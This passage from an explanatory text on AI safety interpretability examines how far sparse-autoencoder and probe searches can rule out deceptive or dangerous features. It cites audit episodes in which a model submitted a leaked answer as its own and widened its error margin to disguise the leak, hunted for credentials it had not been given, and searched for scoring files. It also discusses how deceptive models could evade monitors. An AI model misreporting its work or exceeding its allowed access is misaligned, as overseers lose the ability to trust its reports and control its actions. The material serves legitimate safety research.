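This is a sensible way to discover problems, but it can't reliably clear a particular transcript. The threshold roughly determines how many transcripts the system flags, regardless of how many are bad. Suppose the monitored transcripts resemble the calibration set, and the 3% that contain deception are also the 3% with the highest activations of the deception latent. A cutoff at the top 1% would then miss about two thirds of the deceptive transcripts. Reviewers would still learn from the other third that the model deceives people. But a danger that matches none of the chosen concepts might never come up for review, so using this method means giving up much of the hope that a dictionary would reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

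The inference from silence comes from a closer look at a single episode involving an earlier version of the model. The model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked value as its own without mentioning this. It also widened the stated margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

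Anthropic reports that no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the broad query, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental" rather than a trick to get the answer. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such latents would be active if the model were trying to get the answer on purpose.

There are some reasons to think they would. After the answer appeared, latents for cheating, possessing privileged information, and a "point of no return" all fired strongly. This is a partial positive control, because it shows that the dictionary had latents for relevant concepts and that they could fire in this conversation. The question is also much narrower than whether a model has any dangerous feature, since it concerns one act at one moment.

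In another episode, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored. This search is closer to the suspected act than anything that happened after the leak. But the researchers noticed the episode because the latent fired, so similar searches during which it did not fire could have gone unnoticed, as in Eddington's problem. The example therefore shows that the latent can fire during a deliberate search, but not how often it does.

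A steering experiment offers a different kind of support. In one session the model looked for login credentials it hadn't been given, and a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. When the researchers pushed activations away from this latent's direction, the model stopped considering doing so and worked on the task by ordinary means. If an act depends on a latent in this way, the latent's inactivity is good evidence that the act isn't happening. But Anthropic did not report such an experiment for the database query, and peeking at an answer may depend on different latents.

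In the same experiment, pushing activations towards the latent's direction also reduced the hunting, because the model recognized the danger and refused. So a strongly active warning latent may prevent the act, and the bad acts that go ahead may disproportionately be ones in which the latent was weak. A model could also hunt for an answer without representing this as cheating, perhaps because it classes any useful query as part of debugging.

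The partial control is weaker than it appears because the text changed between the two moments. After the leak, the model reasoned in words about having seen the answer, and a latent for cheating could respond to those words, which a database query does not contain. The latents might be much more sensitive to cheating that the model discusses than to cheating that it carries out without comment. This may also explain the silent deception latents that DeLeeuw and colleagues found.

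Other evidence from the episode is mixed. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions of the moments after the leak included "I accidentally saw the answer", although the company warns that the method can invent details. But latents for rationalizing theft and "just following orders" were active when the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional. The company took this as a sign that the model saw its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. That is hard to reconcile with an accident, unless the latents were responding to the model's later decision to use the answer, which was clearly deliberate.

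Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the query was deliberate, and that concerning latents would fire during 5% of innocent queries. If they would fire during 80% of deliberate ones, finding that they didn't fire reduces the probability to 5%. If they would fire during only 10%, it stays at 19%. Overly broad queries are a common mistake, so an accident was probably the better explanation from the start. "Suggesting" therefore seems about as strong a word as the evidence allows. Researchers could learn more by collecting cases in which a model deliberately wrote such a query and counting how often the latents fired. They would have to find those cases without using the latents.

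False-alarm rates are easier to measure, because innocent cases are plentiful. Anthropic used the activation verbalizer to look for signs that the model suspected it was in a test, and found none in 83% of the model's turns in simulated audits. As a control, it examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found unspoken suspicion in seven, or roughly 0.3%. This suggests a very low false-alarm rate in ordinary work, though Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher when the stakes are high. With $f$ close to zero, how much the 83% matters depends almost entirely on $d$. Measuring $d$ would require turns in which the model is known to suspect a test without saying so, and these are hard to find.

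Anthropic also built a probe for the same suspicion by contrasting prompts that mentioned a test with prompts that didn't. The probe's readings correlated only weakly with judgments based on the verbalizer. Two accurate methods would have agreed, so at least one of them must be missing cases or flagging them wrongly. Anthropic describes the probe as somewhat noisy, so it may be the main source of the disagreement, but a null result from both methods would still be less reassuring than it sounds.

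### From one episode to a whole model

The same issue arises in judging a whole model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might have hidden goals. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks examining the model. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think it likely that the investigation would have caught misalignment that was inactive in the contexts studied.

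These are two rough detection rates for two kinds of danger, and stating them separately is much better than giving one verdict on the search. Suppose "likely" means an 80% chance of detection and "not likely" means 10%, and each kind of danger has a prior probability of 5%, with no chance of both. After a null result, the probability of broadly active goals is about 1.0% and that of the narrow kind is 4.7%. The total has fallen from 10% to 5.8%, and about four fifths of the remaining probability is for the kind that the investigation is bad at finding.

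Repeated searches therefore become less informative. In this example, the first search had a 45% chance of finding a danger if there was one. A second search of the same quality would have only a 23% chance of finding a danger that the first had missed, even if the two searches were otherwise independent. As null results accumulate, the remaining suspicion shifts towards dangers that these searches can hardly detect.

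In the April update, Anthropic discussed the possibility that an earlier model had misaligned goals but never acted on them for fear of being caught. The company considered this very unlikely, mainly because of the models' limited ability to act covertly. It was "further reassured" by its limited work on the internals of recent models. This seems a reasonable use of a weak search, because behavioral tests would have very little power against a model that never acts on its goals, whereas a search of its internals might have some. But the company doesn't estimate that power, so a reader can't tell how much extra reassurance the search should provide.

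Positive findings are easier to use than null results. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that interpretability analyses indicate that the model knows its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it carries them out. A finding multiplies the odds that a feature is present by $d/f$, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If a search has a detection rate of only 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a finding multiplies the odds by 50 and raises a 10% probability to about 85%, but a null result lowers it only to 9.6%. A method can therefore produce many convincing discoveries and still be nearly useless for showing absence.

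How much confidence a null result justifies also depends on the prior, which can change as models improve. Anthropic bases part of its confidence on the absence of coherent misaligned goals in earlier models, but it gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was unusually large. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If auditors had reason to double their initial suspicion from 10% to 20%, a null result from a search with a 60% detection rate would lower it to 9.1%, only slightly below the original 10%.

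## The view that a failed search says little about the worst cases

Auditors most want a null result to rule out the worst dangers, such as a capable model that deliberately deceives its developers, but sceptics doubt that it can. Nanda, who once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, argued the sceptics' case in a 2025 essay.

The essay disputes the argument that testers should look inside a model because a capable deceptive AI could give them whatever answers they want, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda replied that this argument holds behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly, researchers misread latents, and nobody knows what a large model is really computing, so researchers can't check their explanations against it.

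It is especially hard to show that a model has no circuit for deception, because researchers who find none may have missed one. Understanding even 99.99% of the model might not be enough to rule one out. If a model has a billion concepts, Amodei's rough figure for even a small one, that would leave 100,000 that nobody understands, and a deception circuit might need only a few.

Nanda concluded that interpretability might well demonstrate misalignment but that failing to find it is only weak evidence that it is absent. A failed search can still be some evidence, because even a search with a low or unknown detection rate can have some power. The essay also sets a very high bar, tentatively a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, for systems far more intelligent than people. Nanda expected no current line of research, including behavioral methods, to reach that bar, but thought interpretability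 could add a lot of value for less powerful systems.

### Running only the part that is understood

A commenter on the essay proposed that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This would remove any deception circuit in the other 0.1%, so they would not have to infer that none was there.

Another commenter agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda questioned what "understand" means here. In practice, the understood part would probably be a dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, which can contain things that nobody understands. The latents may not represent quite what researchers think, and their exact values may carry extra information.

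Suppose the invented coding assistant has a latent accurately labeled "code review". Its value is 3.1 when someone will read the change and 3.2 when nobody will. The reconstruction preserves this difference, and later layers can use it to control when the assistant leaves a security hole. If 200 latents are active on a token and each value encodes one extra yes-or-no fact, 200 facts would be missing from the labels.

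Researchers could try to close this gap by rounding each value to what its label justifies, such as "off", "weak" or "strong", and then checking that the model still works. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a similar check, the completeness test, in which researchers replace everything outside their explanation with baseline values and see whether the behavior persists. Passing would show that the stripped-down model is still useful, but its safety would depend on how well people understood what remained.

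Nanda accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might answer the objection, but still worried about a very long tail of small heuristics and about what might emerge when many parts that make sense individually work together. Nanda's main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all.

### Dangerous combinations of harmless features

A dangerous concept could be spread over several harmless features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City in Templeton and colleagues' example.

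Auditors can't check every combination. The 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs. At one minute each, one person would need about 100 working years to review the latents and about 600 million to review the pairs. A dangerous combination might also involve five latents rather than two.

*Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay on how AI systems might come to deceive people, argues that an AI can deceive without having a "deception" property. If deceiving people would advance the AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one too. It can do so by recombining general ways of thinking, none of which looks deceptive.

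For example, the coding assistant might represent that one test is slow, that the summary page shows only failures, and that a skipped test doesn't count as a failure. It also has a general habit of looking for the quickest route, so it skips the slow test, and the summary misleads its reader. Each of these features has innocent uses, so a search for a deception feature may find nothing.

*Thoughts on solving deep deception* considers a model that never thinks about how to deceive humans. Such a model could still deceive them, because deception depends on what happens in the environment. The essay also raises the objection that a deceptive agent still has to do the cognitive work of deceiving. This objection is strong for elaborate deception, such as keeping up a false story for weeks, because keeping track of what people believe should leave traces in the model's activations. Simple deception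 may need much less of this work at the time, because the model can learn the behavior in training. For example, if graders reward summaries that happen to hide failures, a model can learn to write such summaries without representing anyone's beliefs.

Composition therefore makes a checklist much less useful, but researchers can still study how features combine. The 200 latents active on a token form only 19,900 pairs, and later layers may respond to few of them. Researchers can start from an action they care about and trace which combinations influence it. They can also look for general patterns of problem-solving, which a model must encode somewhere if it applies them to many tasks.

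If auditors check only individual labels, and every part of a dangerous combination is also present in safe models, they will get the same result from safe and dangerous models, so a null result is no evidence that the combination is absent. If some parts are more common in dangerous models, or if the auditors also trace combinations, a null result is at least weak evidence.

### Variables that a dictionary cannot capture

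*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which are the variables its computations use. A dictionary trained only to reconstruct activations may find features of the activations but miss features of the model.

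Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", or it could learn one latent for each combination of color and shape. If color and shape have perpendicular directions and each contributes 1 to the activation, separate latents give a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single combined latent gives $\sqrt{2}$ with equally good reconstruction. The SAE therefore learns the four combinations, and its dictionary has no latent for "blue", although the model uses that variable.

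The assistant's "no one will check this" feature could disappear in this way. The dictionary might have one latent for unreviewed Python changes and another for unreviewed configuration changes, and a labelling model might call them "Python code" and "configuration files".

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq constructed an example in which no dictionary can recover all the right variables with the right values. A model has 1,000 animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", and 50 attribute features, such as size and furriness. They all share a 50-dimensional part of the activation space, so each animal's direction is a mixture of attribute directions. Some circuits use the animal features, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attributes, such as to infer that a furry animal in the room may trouble people with allergies.

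The difficulty already appears with two attributes and one animal. Let size have the direction $(1, 0)$, furriness $(0, 1)$ and "bear" $(0.8, 0.6)$. When the model represents a bear with strength 1, the activation is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Circuits that read along the three directions get 1 for "bear", 0.8 for size and 0.6 for furriness. But a dictionary rebuilds an activation by adding up its directions, and with these values it gets

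$$1\,(0.8, 0.6) + 0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.6\,(0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2),$$

which is twice the true activation. Halving the values would fix the sum, but the latents would then read 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which are not the values that the circuits use. An SAE has no reason to choose this solution anyway. Its sparsity penalty is proportional to 1.2, compared with 1.4 for the two attributes alone and 1 for "bear" alone. The SAE would therefore activate only "bear".

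A dictionary might still have a latent for size, perhaps learned from text about houses. That latent would not activate for the bear, even while a circuit was using the bear's size. If a dangerous feature worked like size, auditors could miss it however large their dictionary was. A probe trained to detect size would read the bear's size correctly, so this is a weakness of dictionaries rather than of every internal search.

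Some readers objected that a model which represents elephants entirely through attributes has no separate elephant feature, so the attributes are its only basic features. Bushnaq replied that some circuits respond to the elephant direction in particular, and that describing them through 50 attributes would make them very hard to understand. The example shows that such a model is possible, and Bushnaq guesses that real language models often work this way.

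### The strong feature hypothesis

Even in Bushnaq's example, every variable that matters has a direction. There is considerable evidence that language models represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that they represent everything this way, and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. Enumerative safety depends on something like this stronger claim, because otherwise a complete list of directions would not be a complete description of the model. Finding more interpretable latents supports the claim that models represent many things as directions, but does little to establish the strong hypothesis.

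The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess player may picture the board explicitly but have no separate representation of the rule for moving a knight. The rule may exist only in how the player's habits work together. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move because a search through many continuations favored it. The program has to represent its choice somewhere, but it may have no variable that represents the reason.

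Goals can also be tacit. Many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim. If a model pursued a harmful goal in this way, a search for a goal feature would find nothing whether or not the model had the goal, so the null result would be no evidence either way. This seems more worrying for habits that training has reinforced directly than for elaborate deception.

A commenter on the Apollo essay made a more sweeping claim, that interpretability can show what a model is doing but nothing about what it isn't doing. This is too strong in general, because when a search that usually finds a feature finds nothing, that is evidence the feature is absent. But the commenter was concerned with a harder case, in which a model lacks a concept or value it ought to have. For example, a model might be dangerous because it has no concern for honesty, and a search for dangerous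 features could not find that lack. Auditors would have to search for concern for honesty instead, and failing to find it would be a reason to worry.

The usual reply is that another way of breaking down a model may do better. The Apollo essay suggests using activations from several layers, or breaking the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) directly into circuits. Bushnaq favors starting with the circuits and then seeing which directions they read and write. In the animal example, this would reveal both the animals and the attributes. But weights alone may not show what a circuit is about, because the same weights could be safe on one kind of input and unsafe on another. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* offers no conclusive argument against studying activations, as one of its writers agreed in a discussion.

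Some evidence indicates that the choice of method affects what a search finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that changing an SAE's design can reveal new concepts or hide existing ones, and that a new design revealed some previously hidden ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that lie along curved surfaces, where each latent covers only a patch. A latent examined alone may then seem meaningless or be misread, while a group of latents can show the structure. Auditors could therefore search for groups of latents as well as single ones.

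Current sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs may have a lot of room for improvement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions looked fairly good. If a search detects so few features, finding nothing would hardly change auditors' suspicion. But the figure may not apply to auditors' searches, because real models may differ greatly from artificial data and auditors care about particular features rather than an average one.

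### Why the worst dangers may be the hardest to find

A search could find most dangerous features and still miss the ones that matter most. Developers are likely to notice frequent harmful behavior and train it away, so what survives will tend to be rare, and rare features are less likely to get a latent. Other dangerous features may be new, because the model developed them in response to its own training, and reviewers may not recognize a danger that has no name. Nanda adds that a capable AI might learn to organize its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them.

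Suppose auditors think there is a 9% chance that a model has an ordinary dangerous feature and a 1% chance that it has an exotic one, with no chance of both. The exotic feature would do 100 times as much harm. Their search finds ordinary features 90% of the time and exotic ones 5% of the time, without false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has either feature falls from 10% to about 2%, but the expected harm falls by only about 4%.

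The probability of the exotic feature even rises slightly, from 1% to 1.03%. The null result makes the exotic feature a little less likely relative to a safe model, but it is much stronger evidence against the ordinary feature. The auditors have therefore learned a lot about whether the model is dangerous but almost nothing about the worst case. On this view, a null result is evidence, but it may mostly be evidence against dangers other than the worst ones.

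*From Approximation to Emergence* similarly argues that an explanation of a circuit may work on average but omit a pathway that activates only on unusual or adversarial prompts, and that in safety work this can be worse than including redundant parts. The book recommends stress tests on prompts chosen to expose alternative mechanisms. These tests should help auditors find rare features whose triggers they can guess, but should help less with features that nobody has imagined.

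The worst features may not be hard to find. Nanda thinks models have some clean, interpretable structure alongside messy heuristics and half-learned behaviors, and guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part. If so, the features needed for sophisticated deception might be easier to find than many harmless ones. But nobody has shown this, and the guess would be a weak basis for a safety claim.

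### What an imperfect search can add

An internal search with a low detection rate can still be useful if it catches some dangerous models that behavioral tests miss. Suppose behavioral tests catch 50% of dangerous models and an internal search catches 10%. If their errors are independent, together they catch 55%. If the search finds only models that the tests already catch, the total stays at 50%, and if it finds only models that the tests miss, the total rises to 60%.

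*What Lies Beyond Perception* states formally that adding a monitor to a group increases what the group can distinguish only if the new monitor separates two situations that none of the others separates. The coding assistant might write identical code in behavioral tests whether or not it suspects that someone is watching. An internal method that detects the suspicion would then add information that the tests don't provide, even if it missed many other dangers.

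Nanda describes a real case of this kind. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behavior, but the model recognized that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. This appeared to suppress the recognition, so they could resume testing the model's behavior. The intervention did not use a dictionary or require anything close to a full understanding of the model.

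Nanda's team also found that dictionaries were good at suggesting explanations researchers had not expected, but that simpler methods, such as linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations), worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Auditors who worry about a particular concept should therefore probably give more weight to a null result from a good probe than to one from a dictionary. They can't train a probe for a danger that nobody has thought of, so a dictionary may be their best chance of finding it, even when a failure to find it would be weak evidence of its absence.

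Internal searches may have another advantage in commercial models. Companies work hard to make these models' answers seem friendly, which could make the answers less revealing than those of research models. They may have put less of this pressure on the models' internal activity. The advantage could disappear if developers also trained models to avoid triggering the internal search, because a null result might then show only that the training had worked.

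## Does finding a feature depend on the data that activates it?

An SAE learns only from activations, so a feature can influence the dictionary only when it is active in the dictionary's training data. People often write about deception, which gives some hope that a dictionary will have a latent for it, but the most dangerous features may be too rare to get one. Researchers have measured how often simple concepts, such as cities and chemical elements, must appear in the data to get a latent. They have also changed the data to bring out features that a general dictionary misses.

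### Why common features come first

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, contributes an amount $a$ to the activation each time, and overlaps with no other feature. Without a latent for it, the SAE incurs a squared error of $a^2$ whenever the feature is active. With a latent at its best value, $a - \lambda/2$, the remaining error and the sparsity penalty add up to $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Averaged over all the data, the latent therefore saves

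$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2.$$

If two features are equally strong and one is active a thousand times as often, a latent for the common one reduces the training loss a thousand times as much. A rare feature can make up for this by being stronger, but to offset a factor of 100 in frequency, $a - \lambda/2$ has to be ten times as large, however dangerous the feature is.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use this idea to model how an SAE distributes its latents. If every feature is either on or off, the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features. A larger SAE then adds features in order of frequency. The model assumes that features don't overlap and that each latent serves only one of them. Superposition and absorption violate these assumptions, so real SAEs probably follow the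 order only roughly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) still relies on this order when it assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 of 16,384 artificial features.

An experiment on artificial data in *Position*, a paper about whether SAEs learn the same latents each time, shows roughly how strong the bias can be. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) divided 800 features into ten equal groups, with the most common group occurring ten times as often as the rarest, and used an SAE with only 80 latents. A group's share of the latents was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two, although each group contains 80 features.

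Rare features are also slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training signal for a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active. If two latents point in equally wrong directions, the one for the rarer feature gets smaller corrections. The researchers propose a training method that divides out the frequency, so that under idealized conditions all latents improve at the same rate. On artificial data, this method detected the rarest quarter of the features better than every method they compared it with.

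That is encouraging, but the data came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark designed with known features, and even the rarest of these has a base rate of one in 2,000 samples. In a large language model, the features at risk of getting no latent may be thousands of times rarer. Dividing by the frequency also can't help when the frequency is zero.

### The completeness study

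Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that included Feynman as one example of the physicists of his time did not count, but one that singled him out with the word "especially" barely did.

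The researchers tried this with the boroughs of London. Sonnet could list them all when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many areas. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32. Sonnet knew of the other 13 or so even though they found no latents for them.

This test is also a search, so it can miss latents that exist. A borough's latent might have been the sixth most active, or Sonnet might have explained it badly. The 60% may therefore understate how many boroughs have a latent. It may still be more useful to auditors than the true share, because they also need a latent to be active enough to notice and to have a label that names the concept.

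To see what determines which concepts get a latent, the researchers took 100–200 concepts from each of four families: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies, and estimated each frequency by searching for the name in text similar to the data used to train the dictionary. This overcounted some concepts, such as the element lead, whose names have other meanings.

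Elements that the text often mentioned almost always had a latent, whereas those it rarely mentioned did not. The larger the dictionary, the rarer the concepts it included, and the cutoff was similar in all four families. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive latents | Frequency giving a 50% chance |
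|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | just under 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | just under 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three dictionaries' curves nearly coincided. Zipf's law may explain why. Under this law, the $n$th most common item in a collection often has a frequency of about $c/n$, where $c$ is a constant. If a dictionary with $N$ alive latents captures the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of these has a frequency of about $c/N$, which matches the measurements if $c$ is slightly below 1. Templeton and colleagues call the connection speculative.

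By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, it also needs 85 times as much data. Training compute depends on the product of dictionary size and amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of about 7,000.

By this rule, common dangerous concepts are likely to be found. If one document in a thousand mentions deception once, and a typical document has a thousand tokens, the concept occurs about once per million tokens. That is roughly twelve times the cutoff for the largest dictionary, so that dictionary should very probably have a latent for deception.

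A feature near the cutoff is harder to rule out. The 50% chance covers three of the six steps in a search: a latent exists, it fires on a phrase naming the concept, and it gets a suitable label. If each of the other three steps succeeds 90% of the time, the detection rate is about 36%, and a null result lowers the probability that the feature is present from 10% to 6.6%. If the feature is so rare that the chance is 5% rather than 50%, a null result lowers that probability only to 9.7%.

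These estimates may be too optimistic for the invented coding assistant's feature "no one will check this". Researchers can search for every concept in the four families by name, but they can't count how often text activates the assistant's feature unless they can already detect it. However, the rule is about latents devoted to a single concept, and the dictionary may still capture a rarer concept through a combination of latents.

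Rarity can also make features hard to find in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an unsuccessful search for a latent representing purple underparts, using a collection of bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved for the concept showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the small number of such birds in the collection, which gave the SAE too little to learn from.

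### Rare latents can look dead

Auditors may also overlook a latent for a rare feature when the dictionary does contain one. If a latent fires on average once in 100 million tokens, and each token is independent, the chance that it stays silent throughout the ten-million-token sample that defines dead latents is

$$(1 - 10^{-8})^{10^7} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

If a latent is counted as dead when it doesn't fire in a sample of ten million tokens, one that works perfectly but fires on average once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of being counted as dead. The chance is about 43% for a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens, and 99% for one that fires once in a billion. Real tokens aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. A latent for an obscure village may fire ten times in one article and then not again for a billion tokens. It also fires on average once in 100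 million tokens, but a sample of ten million has only about a 1% chance of including such an article.

Most of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary are probably useless, since Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce their number. But if auditors discard every dead latent to save time, the working ones they lose will mostly be for rare features. It would be safer to keep the dead latents and check whether any fire on the audit inputs.

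The rule about alive latents is also harder to apply to larger dictionaries. If a dictionary had a billion latents that each fired about once in a billion tokens, only about 1% of them would fire in a sample of ten million tokens. Researchers would need a much larger sample to identify the rest as alive.

### Rare latents are less stable

Two SAEs trained on the same data may share only 30% of their latents, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports, and rare latents vary most. To measure this, Song and colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens but different random starting points. They paired up the latents from different runs and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical:

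| How often the latent fires, per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latents with similar directions usually represented similar concepts. When a language model rated how similar the explanations of paired latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10, the pairs with the most similar directions averaged 8.3 and those with the least similar averaged 1.7. So if a rare feature has a latent in one run, another run may well have only a poor match for it. The table probably understates the problem, because it omits features that had no latent in either run.

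More data helps, but relying on reconstruction, the usual measure of success, can lead researchers to stop too early. Ghosh and Mathai (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. With much less data, reconstruction often came close to that of the full-data SAEs, but the latents kept becoming more reproducible as data was added. For one type of SAE trained on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

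### The model's data or the dictionary's?

In the completeness study, the dictionary's training data resembled Sonnet's, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other, and Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which frequency mattered. If it was the frequency in Sonnet's training data, a missing latent might mean that Sonnet had never formed a separate feature for the concept. If it was the frequency in the dictionary's data, Sonnet might have the feature, and the dictionary might have had too few examples of it.

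One way to separate the two is to keep the model fixed and change the dictionary's data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each for the same layer, one on 400 million tokens of ordinary web text and the other on 400 million tokens of conversations between people and chatbots. They put the web text into the model's chat format too, so a difference in formatting could not explain the results.

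Kissane and colleagues then ran a kind of positive control by looking for a direction they already knew the model had. Models that refuse harmful requests have a "refusal direction", which researchers can find without an SAE. They found it by subtracting the average activation at the end of 64 harmless instructions from the average for 64 harmful ones. The dictionary trained on web text did badly, needing more than 32 latents to match the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did.

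In the chat dictionary, the two most important latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text dictionary, one of the top two fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, and the other fired mostly at the end of the assistant's replies. An auditor reading descriptions of these two latents would have had little reason to connect them with refusal. Yet the web-text dictionary didn't look broken by ordinary standards, since it explained 75% of the variance in activations on chat data, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary.

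Kissane and colleagues suspect that a latent for harmful instructions wasn't worth learning because web text contains a lot about harm but few harmful instructions. The dictionary trained on web text did have a latent that seemed to represent references to harm in general, often firing on words such as "terrorists". This is a problem for the argument that text about a dangerous act will provide a latent for the act, because the dictionary learned something related but too coarse to represent what the model's refusals depended on.

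They also trained SAEs on the base model, which had not yet been trained to chat. The base model's SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's SAE trained on web text. For this direction, the SAE's training data mattered more than which version of the model it was trained on.

The experiment covered one small model and one direction, with a single SAE for each combination of model and data. But in September 2024 Anthropic reported a second case, involving Claude 3 Sonnet. Even its largest dictionary for that model had few latents specific to a particular dangerous subject, and the closest ones concerned dangerous and illegal goods more broadly. After the researchers added synthetic text on the subject to the dictionary-training data, the latents that best identified harmful prompts were much more specific. They described this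 result as informal and preliminary.

In both cases, a dictionary trained on different data found more specific latents in the same model, so their earlier absence was little evidence of what the model represented. The model's own training data also matter. A model trained on very few examples of a concept may represent it weakly or not at all, and changing the dictionary's data can't reveal a feature the model lacks.

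### Dictionaries for a chosen subject

Auditors can train the dictionary on data in which the features they worry about are active more often. Suppose ordinary text activates the coding assistant's "no one will check this" feature once in 100 million tokens. By the rule from the completeness study, a dictionary would need about 100 million alive latents to have an even chance of including it. If the auditors replace 1% of the text with transcripts of the assistant's work, in which the feature is active once in 10,000 tokens, its overall frequency rises to about once in a million tokens. A dictionary should then need only about a million alive latents for the same chance.

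This also makes a null result more informative. If a dictionary trained on such transcripts has no latent for the feature, the assistant probably lacks the feature. A dictionary trained only on web text would probably lack one whether or not the assistant had the feature. But the auditors need transcripts of situations in which the assistant would use the feature if it had it, and they have to guess what those situations are.

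Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a less resource-intensive method that adapts an existing SAE. They started with about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and searched a large collection of web text for similar passages, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. They then trained a general SAE further on these passages and, for comparison, trained a copy of it further on the general collection.

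To check which rare concepts the SAEs had learned, they listed the ten tokens whose probability each latent raises most. The specialized SAE's lists included significantly more of the tokens that are rare in physics papers, many of them technical terms. This test is indirect, since a latent can make a word more likely without representing the concept behind it.

In a second test, closer to practical use, the researchers took a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions from their biographies but had learned to rely on their gender. After they removed latents that carried information about gender, accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialized ones. The search for training text had needed only five example biographies.

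Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that rare cases count for more. Normal training minimizes the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ on a batch of examples. They instead minimize

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

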